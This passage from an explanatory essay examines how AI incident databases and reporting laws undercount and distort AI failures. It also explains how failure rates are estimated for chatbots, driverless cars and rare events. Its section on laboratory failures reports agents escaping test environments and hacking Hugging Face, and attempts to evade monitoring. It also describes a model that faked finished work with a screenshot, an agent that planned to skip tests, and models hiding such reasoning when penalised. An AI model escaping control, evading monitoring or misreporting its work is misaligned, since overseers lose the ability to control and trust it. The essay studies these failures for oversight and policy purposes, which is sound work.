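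Whether a failure gets recorded depends on the type of harm as well as the company. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favor harm that is sudden, dramatic and unmistakably due to AI, especially if it happens to an English speaker who was using a consumer product and is willing to talk about it. A screenshot of a chatbot's shocking reply can go viral, but reporters have much less to write about when harm builds up slowly or affects a great many people slightly. The databases still record some of these harms. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for YouTube reportedly recommending videos about election fraud most often to the users who were already most skeptical of the result.

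Company filings could in principle fill the gaps that the news leaves, because companies that file with the Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked whether each company had mentioned the relevant type. The companies had done so for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings mentioned the first type of risk both before and after the incident, but never mentioned the second.

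Even the 67 percent is a generous measure of openness, because a general warning that AI may produce errors counts as a match. Company filings mentioned the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7 percent). Companies may have acknowledged other incidents elsewhere, but Richards and colleagues found little sign of this in the AI Incident Database. Its editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

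The people who submit reports also introduce biases. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read one about an incident, rather than searching systematically. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by its sound, and suspected that the number partly reflected the interests of a small team of editors. One prolific submitter told them about looking for articles on an incident only until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

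Automated collection does not depend on a few volunteers, but it does not reliably distinguish one event from another. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. Many were duplicates, and others were composite stories about how chatbots tend to respond to suicidal users. With both removed, three individual cases remained. Because of the monitor's four-day window, a lawsuit filed months after an incident can easily appear as a new event.

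The same search of the AI Incident Database returned twelve entries. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on OpenAI's own figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thinking. Together, the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. An "incident" can therefore be one death or many thousands of conversations. Both databases also contain only a tiny part of the total. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate, by extrapolating from percentages that OpenAI published, that chatbots gave such responses in about 4 million American conversations in 2025.

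These problems carry over when researchers pool the catalogs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, and the AI Incident Database only 47. Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates, but most of the paper's evidence on how AI harms children still comes from news stories that one automated system selected.

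### How reliable is a single entry?

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain from experience why many entries stay uncertain. Editors work from news articles, legal allegations and other public documents, which often leave out how the system worked or how many people it harmed. The company involved usually knows more, but its customers may have altered the system, its logs may never have captured the relevant events, or somebody may have destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave some facts permanently unknown.

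Developers can struggle to explain failures of their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

It can also be impossible to establish that the AI caused the harm. If a man kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, nobody can rerun those months without the chatbot, so the catalog entry remains closer to an allegation than a finding.

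The dates in incident catalogs are less certain than they look. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, and that the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. It is also debatable whether the scandal is one incident or one for every family. Missing start dates are common. Allmendinger and colleagues had none for 865 of their 1,901 matched incidents and had to use the date under which a database listed the event.

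Labels for causes are even less reliable. In Jiao and colleagues' study, two researchers independently coded a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on which failure lay behind the harm was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, firm conclusions require at least 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call all their findings about failures provisional. Agreement on the category of harm was a little better, at 0.73.

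Records of agent failures often lack the information an investigator would need. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Suppose an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger. It may have misunderstood the request, followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or run into a fault in the code that connects it to its tools. A news report would read much the same in all three cases, although the causes have quite different implications for other agents.

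### The tank classifier and the rogue drone

In one of the most repeated stories in AI, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well at first, but on new photographs it does no better than chance. It had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

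Gwern Branwen, whose collection of examples fed into Krakovna's list, looked for the source of the tank story and concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the failure probably never happened. The versions disagree about almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network was picking up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled attending a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks, where he suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

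A 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall best fits Fredkin's memory. It reports no such failure, and their method of preparing the photographs seems to have removed differences in overall brightness. The Army then classified the project's final reports, which left little published work to check the rumor against. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story in 1992, calling it a "legend" in an article but dropping that word in a book the same year.

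The tank story also became *Incident 29* in the AI Incident Database, where the description calls it "potentially apocryphal". Editors attached *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* to the entry as a report, and in 2022 they listed the story among former incidents that they had converted to issues after revising their definition. The MIT classifier nonetheless labeled the entry as an AI pursuing its own goals. A program that counts labels will therefore include the story as such a case without showing the doubts recorded in the entry.

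The story of the rogue drone was corrected much faster. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he described a simulated drone that was assigned to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the missiles, so it attacked the human who told it not to. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. The defense news site TWZ compared the account to the *Terminator* films. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes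 his clarification: "We've never run that experiment."

Such failures do happen, even though both stories needed correcting. Branwen accepts that networks learn accidental features of their training data, and OpenAI's circling boat is a well-documented case of a system with a badly chosen score. But both stories began as somebody's idea of what an AI might do. When a catalog records such an idea as an event, people can end up citing a prediction as evidence for itself. People also repeat good stories they doubt, as Branwen found several writers had done with the tank story.

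Most entries have far better support than these two. But requiring sources, as the Agent Incident Registry does, is only a partial safeguard, because Hamilton's talk would have met that requirement for about a day.

### Failures inside laboratories

AI companies are usually the first users of their own most capable models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that they may also run these models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, especially when testing what a model can do. The failures most relevant to advanced AI therefore tend to happen first inside companies, where reporters cannot see them. Outsiders mostly learn of these failures if the company chooses to disclose them or if an agent affects someone outside the company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked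 Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

Catalogs may miss a great many failures. In *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes, all from recent months, included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitoring. Two months later, the AI Incident Database had about 1,800 entries in total.

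Dividing one number by the other would not show how much the databases miss. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total includes both tests and real-world use, and both failed and successful attempts. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm, and the AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that stay inside a test. The total may also include the same failure thousands of times because a company kept repeating the same test, whereas the database's editors would combine close repeats.

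The total also depends on how much the companies test. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 15,000 attempts, while a company that ran no such experiment would have none to report. The absence of laboratory failures from the public catalogs is very weak evidence that such failures don't occur.

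Reporting laws could bring more of them into the open, but the existing ones are narrow. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at levels that range from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but Arnold and Llerena explain that an incident has to meet several conditions at once:

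- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The way it happened demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach might fail the first condition, because the agents may have used every available means to finish their task without trying to conceal anything. It arguably meets the second, since the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena judged in July that the law arguably did not apply. California officials later said the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance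 research group GovAI.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection seems right to me as a matter of logic—

a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or what an event implies about catastrophic risk, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. Even when the law does apply, the developer has to supply little more than a date and a short summary, and the state need not publish it.

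The European Union's AI Act covers many more systems. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues note that these bodies have no duty to combine the reports or make them public, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But according to GovAI, the EU does not require an independent investigation, nor must developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that reporting rules in both places cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

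A failure can thus pass the first three of the six filters inside a company and still go no further. As long as disclosure is mostly voluntary, the public record will also depend on which companies are candid. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, so a more open company may well look more dangerous.

Greater capability may also make failures harder to detect. Anyone watching OpenAI's boat can see it going in circles. Arnold and Llerena cite a more recent case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A hurried reviewer could have mistaken the screenshot for finished work. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping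 the tests. They also cite evidence that penalizing a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behavior. A developer who trained a model this way might see fewer recorded failures even if the model failed just as often.

Other factors make failures more likely to be recorded. Companies examine their most capable models closely, and a failure with large effects will attract attention even if its cause is subtle. It is hard to say whether these factors outweigh the ones that keep failures out of the record, because we would need to know about the failures nobody has found.

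### Do the biases cancel out in a trend?

Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial defense of biased data. If a source of bias is stable, it cancels out when one compares two periods. Suppose that N₁ failures happen in the first year and N₂ in the second, and that the chances of reaching a database are P₁ and P₂. The ratio of recorded failures is then

(P₂ / P₁) × (N₂ / N₁).

If P₁ and P₂ are equal, the first fraction is 1 and the recorded trend matches the real one. This holds whether the database records half of the failures or one in a thousand, as long as the share stays the same and the numbers are large enough to rule out chance.

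The share of failures that get recorded is hard to keep constant. Mengesha and colleagues assume a fixed method of measurement, but the AI Incident Database revised its definition in 2022, and press interest in AI has grown enormously since ChatGPT was released late that year. Small changes compound, just as small biases do. If the chance of passing each of the six filters rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the number of recorded failures rises by 77 percent even if the number of actual failures stays the same. Duplicates can also distort a trend. In the search for chatbots and self-harm, entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composites, the count rose from one case to three, which is far too few to establish a trend.

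A trend can mislead even if each bias is stable, because the mix of failures may change. In the invented example from before, with 1,000 failures like the crash and 1,000 like the credit model, the database records about 547 of the 2,000. If the credit failures double the next year and the crashes stay level, the real total rises by 50 percent, but the recorded total rises by 3 percent, to about 563. The biases cancel best within one type of failure and one source, over a short period.

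Laboratory failures do not meet these conditions well, because the public learns only about the ones that companies look for and choose to release or that outsiders find. In September 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed several agent failures within days of each other, while OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done. A chart of those failures by date of disclosure would show a jump even if the agents had been failing at a steady rate all year.

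## Can incident counts be turned into failure rates?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor records many more, with a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. As with Yampolskiy's timeline, greater use could explain the rise even if the systems had become safer, so these counts alone don't show that AI systems fail at a higher rate than they used to.

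### What a count consists of

For one type of failure over one period,

C = E × r × P,

where C is the number of recorded failures and E is exposure, the number of opportunities for a failure, such as conversations held or miles driven. The failure rate r is failures divided by exposure, and P is the chance that a failure passes all the filters between the event and the database. The equation is true by definition, so it can't tell anyone what the failure rate is. It does show what else one has to know. Comparing two years gives

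r₂ / r₁ = (C₂ / C₁) ÷ [(E₂ / E₁) × (P₂ / P₁)].

The AI Incident Database's count grew 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025, which is compatible with a falling, rising or nearly unchanged failure rate. If the chance of recording a failure stayed the same and use doubled, the failure rate fell by 22 percent, since 1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78. If that chance stayed the same and use grew by only 25 percent, the rate rose by 24 percent. If use and the chance of recording each grew by 25 percent, the rate hardly changed.

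The counts also keep changing because editors go on adding incidents from past years. Editors have had a year longer to add incidents from 2024 than from 2025, so comparing today's counts for the two years will somewhat understate the growth.

A worse problem is that the yearly total has no single measure of exposure to divide by. It combines car crashes, deepfake scams, wrongful arrests and chatbot conversations, and a failure rate for AI as a whole would need a common unit for miles, faked videos, police searches and chats. No such unit exists. At best, incident counts could give a rate for one type of failure in one kind of use.

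Surveys avoid part of this problem because they measure how many members of a known group had incidents. In a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. But these rates are per organization, so they don't adjust for changes in how much AI each organization uses.

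### Incidents against usage for frontier AI

Insurers need some idea of the failure rate to price a policy. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build the AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They had no single measure of failures or of use, so they averaged several measures of each, with every series set to 1 in its first year, usually 2023.

Trout and colleagues' incident index combines generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts, removed content and reports of child exploitation material. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. By 2025 the incident index had grown 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per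 unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent. They recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception used only company disclosures to measure incidents, and they attributed it to missing data for 2023.

This is decent evidence that recorded trouble has grown more slowly than use. It is much weaker evidence about failure rates, because dividing a count by exposure gives the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure is recorded (r × P). An 80 percent drop in that chance would produce the same result even if the technology had not improved. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop being news. They also concede that the index is a weak measure of what they want to capture. For example, a copyright lawsuit is not a malfunction, and a banned account may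 reflect harm that the company prevented.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on which series one compares. Public incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7 percent of its starting value. OpenAI's moderation figures and the number of messages sent to ChatGPT are the only pair of series that come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025 the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so their ratio fell by only 12.5 percent, while the full index fell by about 56 percent a year on average. Better detection may explain why the moderation figures kept pace with messages, but that is again a change in P.

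### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues were trying to work out a failure rate when they estimated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. The exposure was the number of conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No database counts such conversations, so they built the estimate in three steps.

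1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues interpolate between these figures, assume that 18 percent of the users are American, and scale up to all chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic. American users of chatbots then grow from about 34 million a week to 243 million over the two years.
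2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, that gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Bad responses.** OpenAI had also tested how often successive models responded badly to such conversations. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues take the share of bad responses to be 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. Multiplying month by month gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

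| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation (rate) | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On this estimate, total harm rose even though each conversation became a good deal safer. (The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55". The intended fraction is 1.7/3.) Someone who looked only at the number of bad responses would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

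The estimate depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's users. The second is that every chatbot responds as OpenAI's default model did, even companion apps that are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user says. The third is that a percentage OpenAI published once, late in 2025, holds for two years. OpenAI also ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. That would affect the level of the rate more than the direction of the change.

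Mengesha and colleagues calculated the 4 million bad responses by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages; nobody counted them. Dividing this harm figure by exposure therefore just returns an average of those percentages. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is OpenAI's own finding about its models, weighted by how many people were using chatbots at the time. The incident databases supplied only a minimum, which was too far below 4 million to affect the estimate.

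Yearly totals hide a sharp fall in bad responses during the second year. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and roughly 150,000 by July 2025. By December, the number of users had grown further, but the share of bad responses was down to 8 percent, leaving about 29,000 a week. Harm therefore increased between the two years as a whole, but was slightly lower at the end of the period than at the start. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method represents a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change.

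They also calculated a probability for each possible verdict. They gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning that the true value lies between half and double the estimate with 95 percent probability. The factor for exposure was 1.5. A program then drew many random values from those ranges and calculated the resulting trends. The probabilities were 58.6 percent for "mitigating" (more exposure, lower rate), 9.8 percent for "escalating" (more exposure, higher rate) and 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable".

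The 58.6 percent is lower than the simulated chance that the rate fell (a little over 80 percent with those settings) because the method deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. But the program draws harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate was built from the exposure estimate. If there were fewer users than Mengesha and colleagues estimate, both numbers would be too high by the same proportion and the rate would not change. Most of the real uncertainty is about whether OpenAI's percentages hold for other companies' chatbots and for ordinary conversations, and the factors used to represent that uncertainty are rough guesses.

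### Attacks

The same method gave no verdict on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. The harm figures come from a yearly analysis of data breaches by Verizon, the telecommunications company. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the victim's size in most of the sector's cases, and its contributors change from year to year, so the drop at large firms may well be noise. Verizon also does not record whether the attackers used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that practically all sophisticated attackers now do.

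Exposure is even harder to measure. The right denominator is the number of attacks, including those that failed, but attackers do not announce their attempts and firms mostly deal with failed ones privately. In the second period, about 96 percent of the recorded incidents at large financial firms were successful breaches. Attackers surely succeed less often than that. Most failed attacks are missing from the data, so the apparent success rate mainly reflects which attacks come to Verizon's attention.

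Exposure to accidents roughly follows use, and companies often know how much people use their products. Exposure to attacks is harder to estimate because attackers choose the target and the timing, and have good reason to keep both secret. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake investment scams, largely for this reason. They also gave up on classifying wrongful arrests due to face recognition, because state and local police carry out most of the searches and nobody keeps an inventory of them.

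### Correcting for delay, attention and missing reports

Public health agencies have long had to work with late and incomplete reports of disease. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these agencies' methods to AI incidents. Besides dividing incident counts by exposure, it corrects for reporting delay and media attention.

The correction for delay divides the current count by the share of reports that would normally have arrived by now, based on past delays. For example, if half of all incidents of some type are reported within three months, and the database now holds 20 incidents from three months ago, the eventual number is probably about 40. The correction matters for driverless cars, where the average delay was 170 days, but hardly matters for deepfakes, where the typical delay since 2021 has been one day.

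Abraham and colleagues measure media attention by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". As a stand-in for exposure, they use the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers gave to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, with older stars counting for less. They fit a statistical model that predicts the number of incidents from these two measures, and treat what the model leaves unexplained as a sign of the underlying risk. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the corrected series jumps earlier, in March 2022.

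That result depends on two questionable stand-ins. Programmers' bookmarks may have little to do with how many fakes criminals make. Google searches, the stand-in for attention, are partly an effect of harm, because people search after a spectacular fraud. Removing everything that rises and falls with searches may therefore remove some of the real incidents too.

Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against better records for driverless cars. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. From 2019 to early 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database recorded between zero and four incidents. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step, and allowing for late reports raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues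 also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to read trends from news-based counts, because reporters often write about driverless cars and there are few types of failure that the database should cover better. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the industry have to interpret the data. As a demonstration, they used the database entries alone to identify when the company Cruise arrived on California's roads in 2022 and when it left in 2023, but this was a weak test because they already knew the history.

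Another approach is to accept that the unreported share is unknown and work out how much difference it could make. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a technique from the economist Charles Manski that gives a range instead of a single estimate. They don't apply it to real incidents, but a simple version is easy to work out, since the true growth in failures is the recorded growth multiplied by P₁ / P₂. Suppose we know only that between 50 and 90 percent of failures went unrecorded each year, so P was between 0.1 and 0.5. The recorded growth of 1.55-fold is then compatible with anything from a 69 percent fall in failures to a nearly eightfold rise. Calculating a failure rate also requires dividing the number of failures by exposure, which is equally uncertain.

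### Driverless cars

Driverless cars come closest to having everything needed to calculate a failure rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The companies know how far their cars have driven. Human drivers on the same streets are an obvious comparison group.

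Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that driverless miles grew from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork. The industry had not published a total, so they scaled up from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share. The lower estimate alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher one about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 figure, so it seems fairly safe to say that the rate fell.

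A comparison with human drivers needs more care, because people do not report every scraped bumper. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, therefore counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. The researchers started with 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and judged only 22 percent to be police-reportable. Of those, 64 happened in autonomous mode, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Over roughly 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

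| Drivers | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driverless operators, 2024 (Mengesha and colleagues) | Any federal report of injury or property damage | 9.4 |
| All driverless operators, 2025 (Mengesha and colleagues) | The same | 5.4 |
| Waymo, to the end of 2024 (IIHS) | Crashes that a person would typically report to the police | 1.28 |
| Human drivers in comparable areas (IIHS) | The same | 4.06 |

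Under the same definition of a crash, driverless cars crash less than a third as often as people. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the expected number of crashes is about 64, random variation would typically move the actual number by 16 or so in either direction, which puts Waymo's rate between 1.0 and 1.6. Comparing the first row with the last would wrongly suggest that driverless cars crash more than twice as often as people, because the two rows define crashes differently.

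Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more than five times the distance. For about 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95 percent. From these figures we can estimate how many crashes each claim is based on. If 841 is 82 percent of the expected total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo had about 185. By the same arithmetic, human drivers would have had about 58 of the most serious crashes and Waymo had three.

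Three crashes are too few to give a precise estimate. If such crashes happen at random, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. That is still impressive, but a few weeks with more crashes than usual could noticeably change the headline figure.

Outside researchers broadly support Waymo's claims and disagree mostly about how widely they apply. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and its president called the cars safer "on a limited scale". Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo takes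 its human benchmark from surface streets, so the comparison doesn't cover freeways either.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober driver should expect a smaller safety advantage.

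To use this data, IIHS's researchers had to read the written description of each crash and judge whether a person would have reported it. They say this will be unsustainable as the number of cars grows, and IIHS wants the federal reporting system improved. Chatbots and coding agents have no comparable reporting system.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The most worrying failures may never have happened, so there is no count from which to calculate a rate. Statisticians can still learn something from a record with no failures by using a simple method called the rule of three.

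As before, if a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so we can rule out any p for which the chance of a clean record is below 5 percent. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

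p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. This is only an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

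Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. But the rule requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries. A single fatal crash would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 fatal crashes, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate.

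A company that examined a million chatbot conversations and found no instance of some terrible response could put the rate below three in a million. If 850 million people each had one conversation a week, that bound would still allow about 2,500 such responses every week. The failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each response might be.

### New models and new uses

The rule of three works only if p is the same on every trial, the trials are independent, and someone would notice a failure. It applies to future use only if the trials resemble that use. AI systems break these conditions rather easily.

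Each new model has its own p. If a developer retrains a chatbot after a million clean conversations, the old bound is relevant to the new model only if there is some other reason to think the two models behave alike in the respect that matters. Waymo's figures have this problem to some extent, since they average over years in which the company kept changing its software. Suppose an update tripled the rate of injury crashes. Over the next 5 million miles, the cars would have about ten such crashes instead of three or four, but Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.68 to 0.71 per million miles.

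A new use can be just as misleading, even if the system doesn't change. Suppose a system fails whenever it meets a certain situation and never otherwise, and the situation comes up once in 10,000 uses. After 3,000 uses, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody has seen a failure. If nobody has, the rule gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, which is correct because the true rate is one in 10,000. But if the system is then given a different job, in which the situation comes up once in every ten uses, it will fail 10 percent of the time, a hundred times the bound. An attacker can raise the failure rate in the same way by finding the situation and repeating it.

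Large numbers of trials may also be weaker evidence than they seem. A company might run each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times and see no failures. If failure depends almost entirely on the prompt, the million results are effectively only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 in 1,000 than 3 in a million. The copies of a model that millions of people use at once are not independent either, because they share the same faults.

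For agents, the unit of exposure is changing. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. An agent that fails half as often per hour but works four times as long on each task fails about twice as often per task. Whether it has become more reliable depends on which rate one uses, and a customer whose files it might delete probably cares about the rate per task.

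Insurers usually deal with a new risk by offering limited cover, collecting claims and adjusting their prices. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for frontier AI, because by the time the claims arrive, customers will be using different models for different work. They suggest basing prices partly on fresh tests of each customer's system. Testing the actual model on its own tasks avoids much of the problem of applying old evidence to new systems, but the rule of three applies to these tests too. An agent that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure could still fail 3,000 times a year if it handles a million tasks in that time.

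## Do many small failures foretell a large one?

Most incident reporting rests on the idea that minor events and disasters have the same causes, so minor events can serve as warnings. If that holds for AI, we could use a catalog of small harms to learn about large ones that nobody has seen yet. Other industries have been testing the idea for decades, with mixed results.

### Heinrich's triangle

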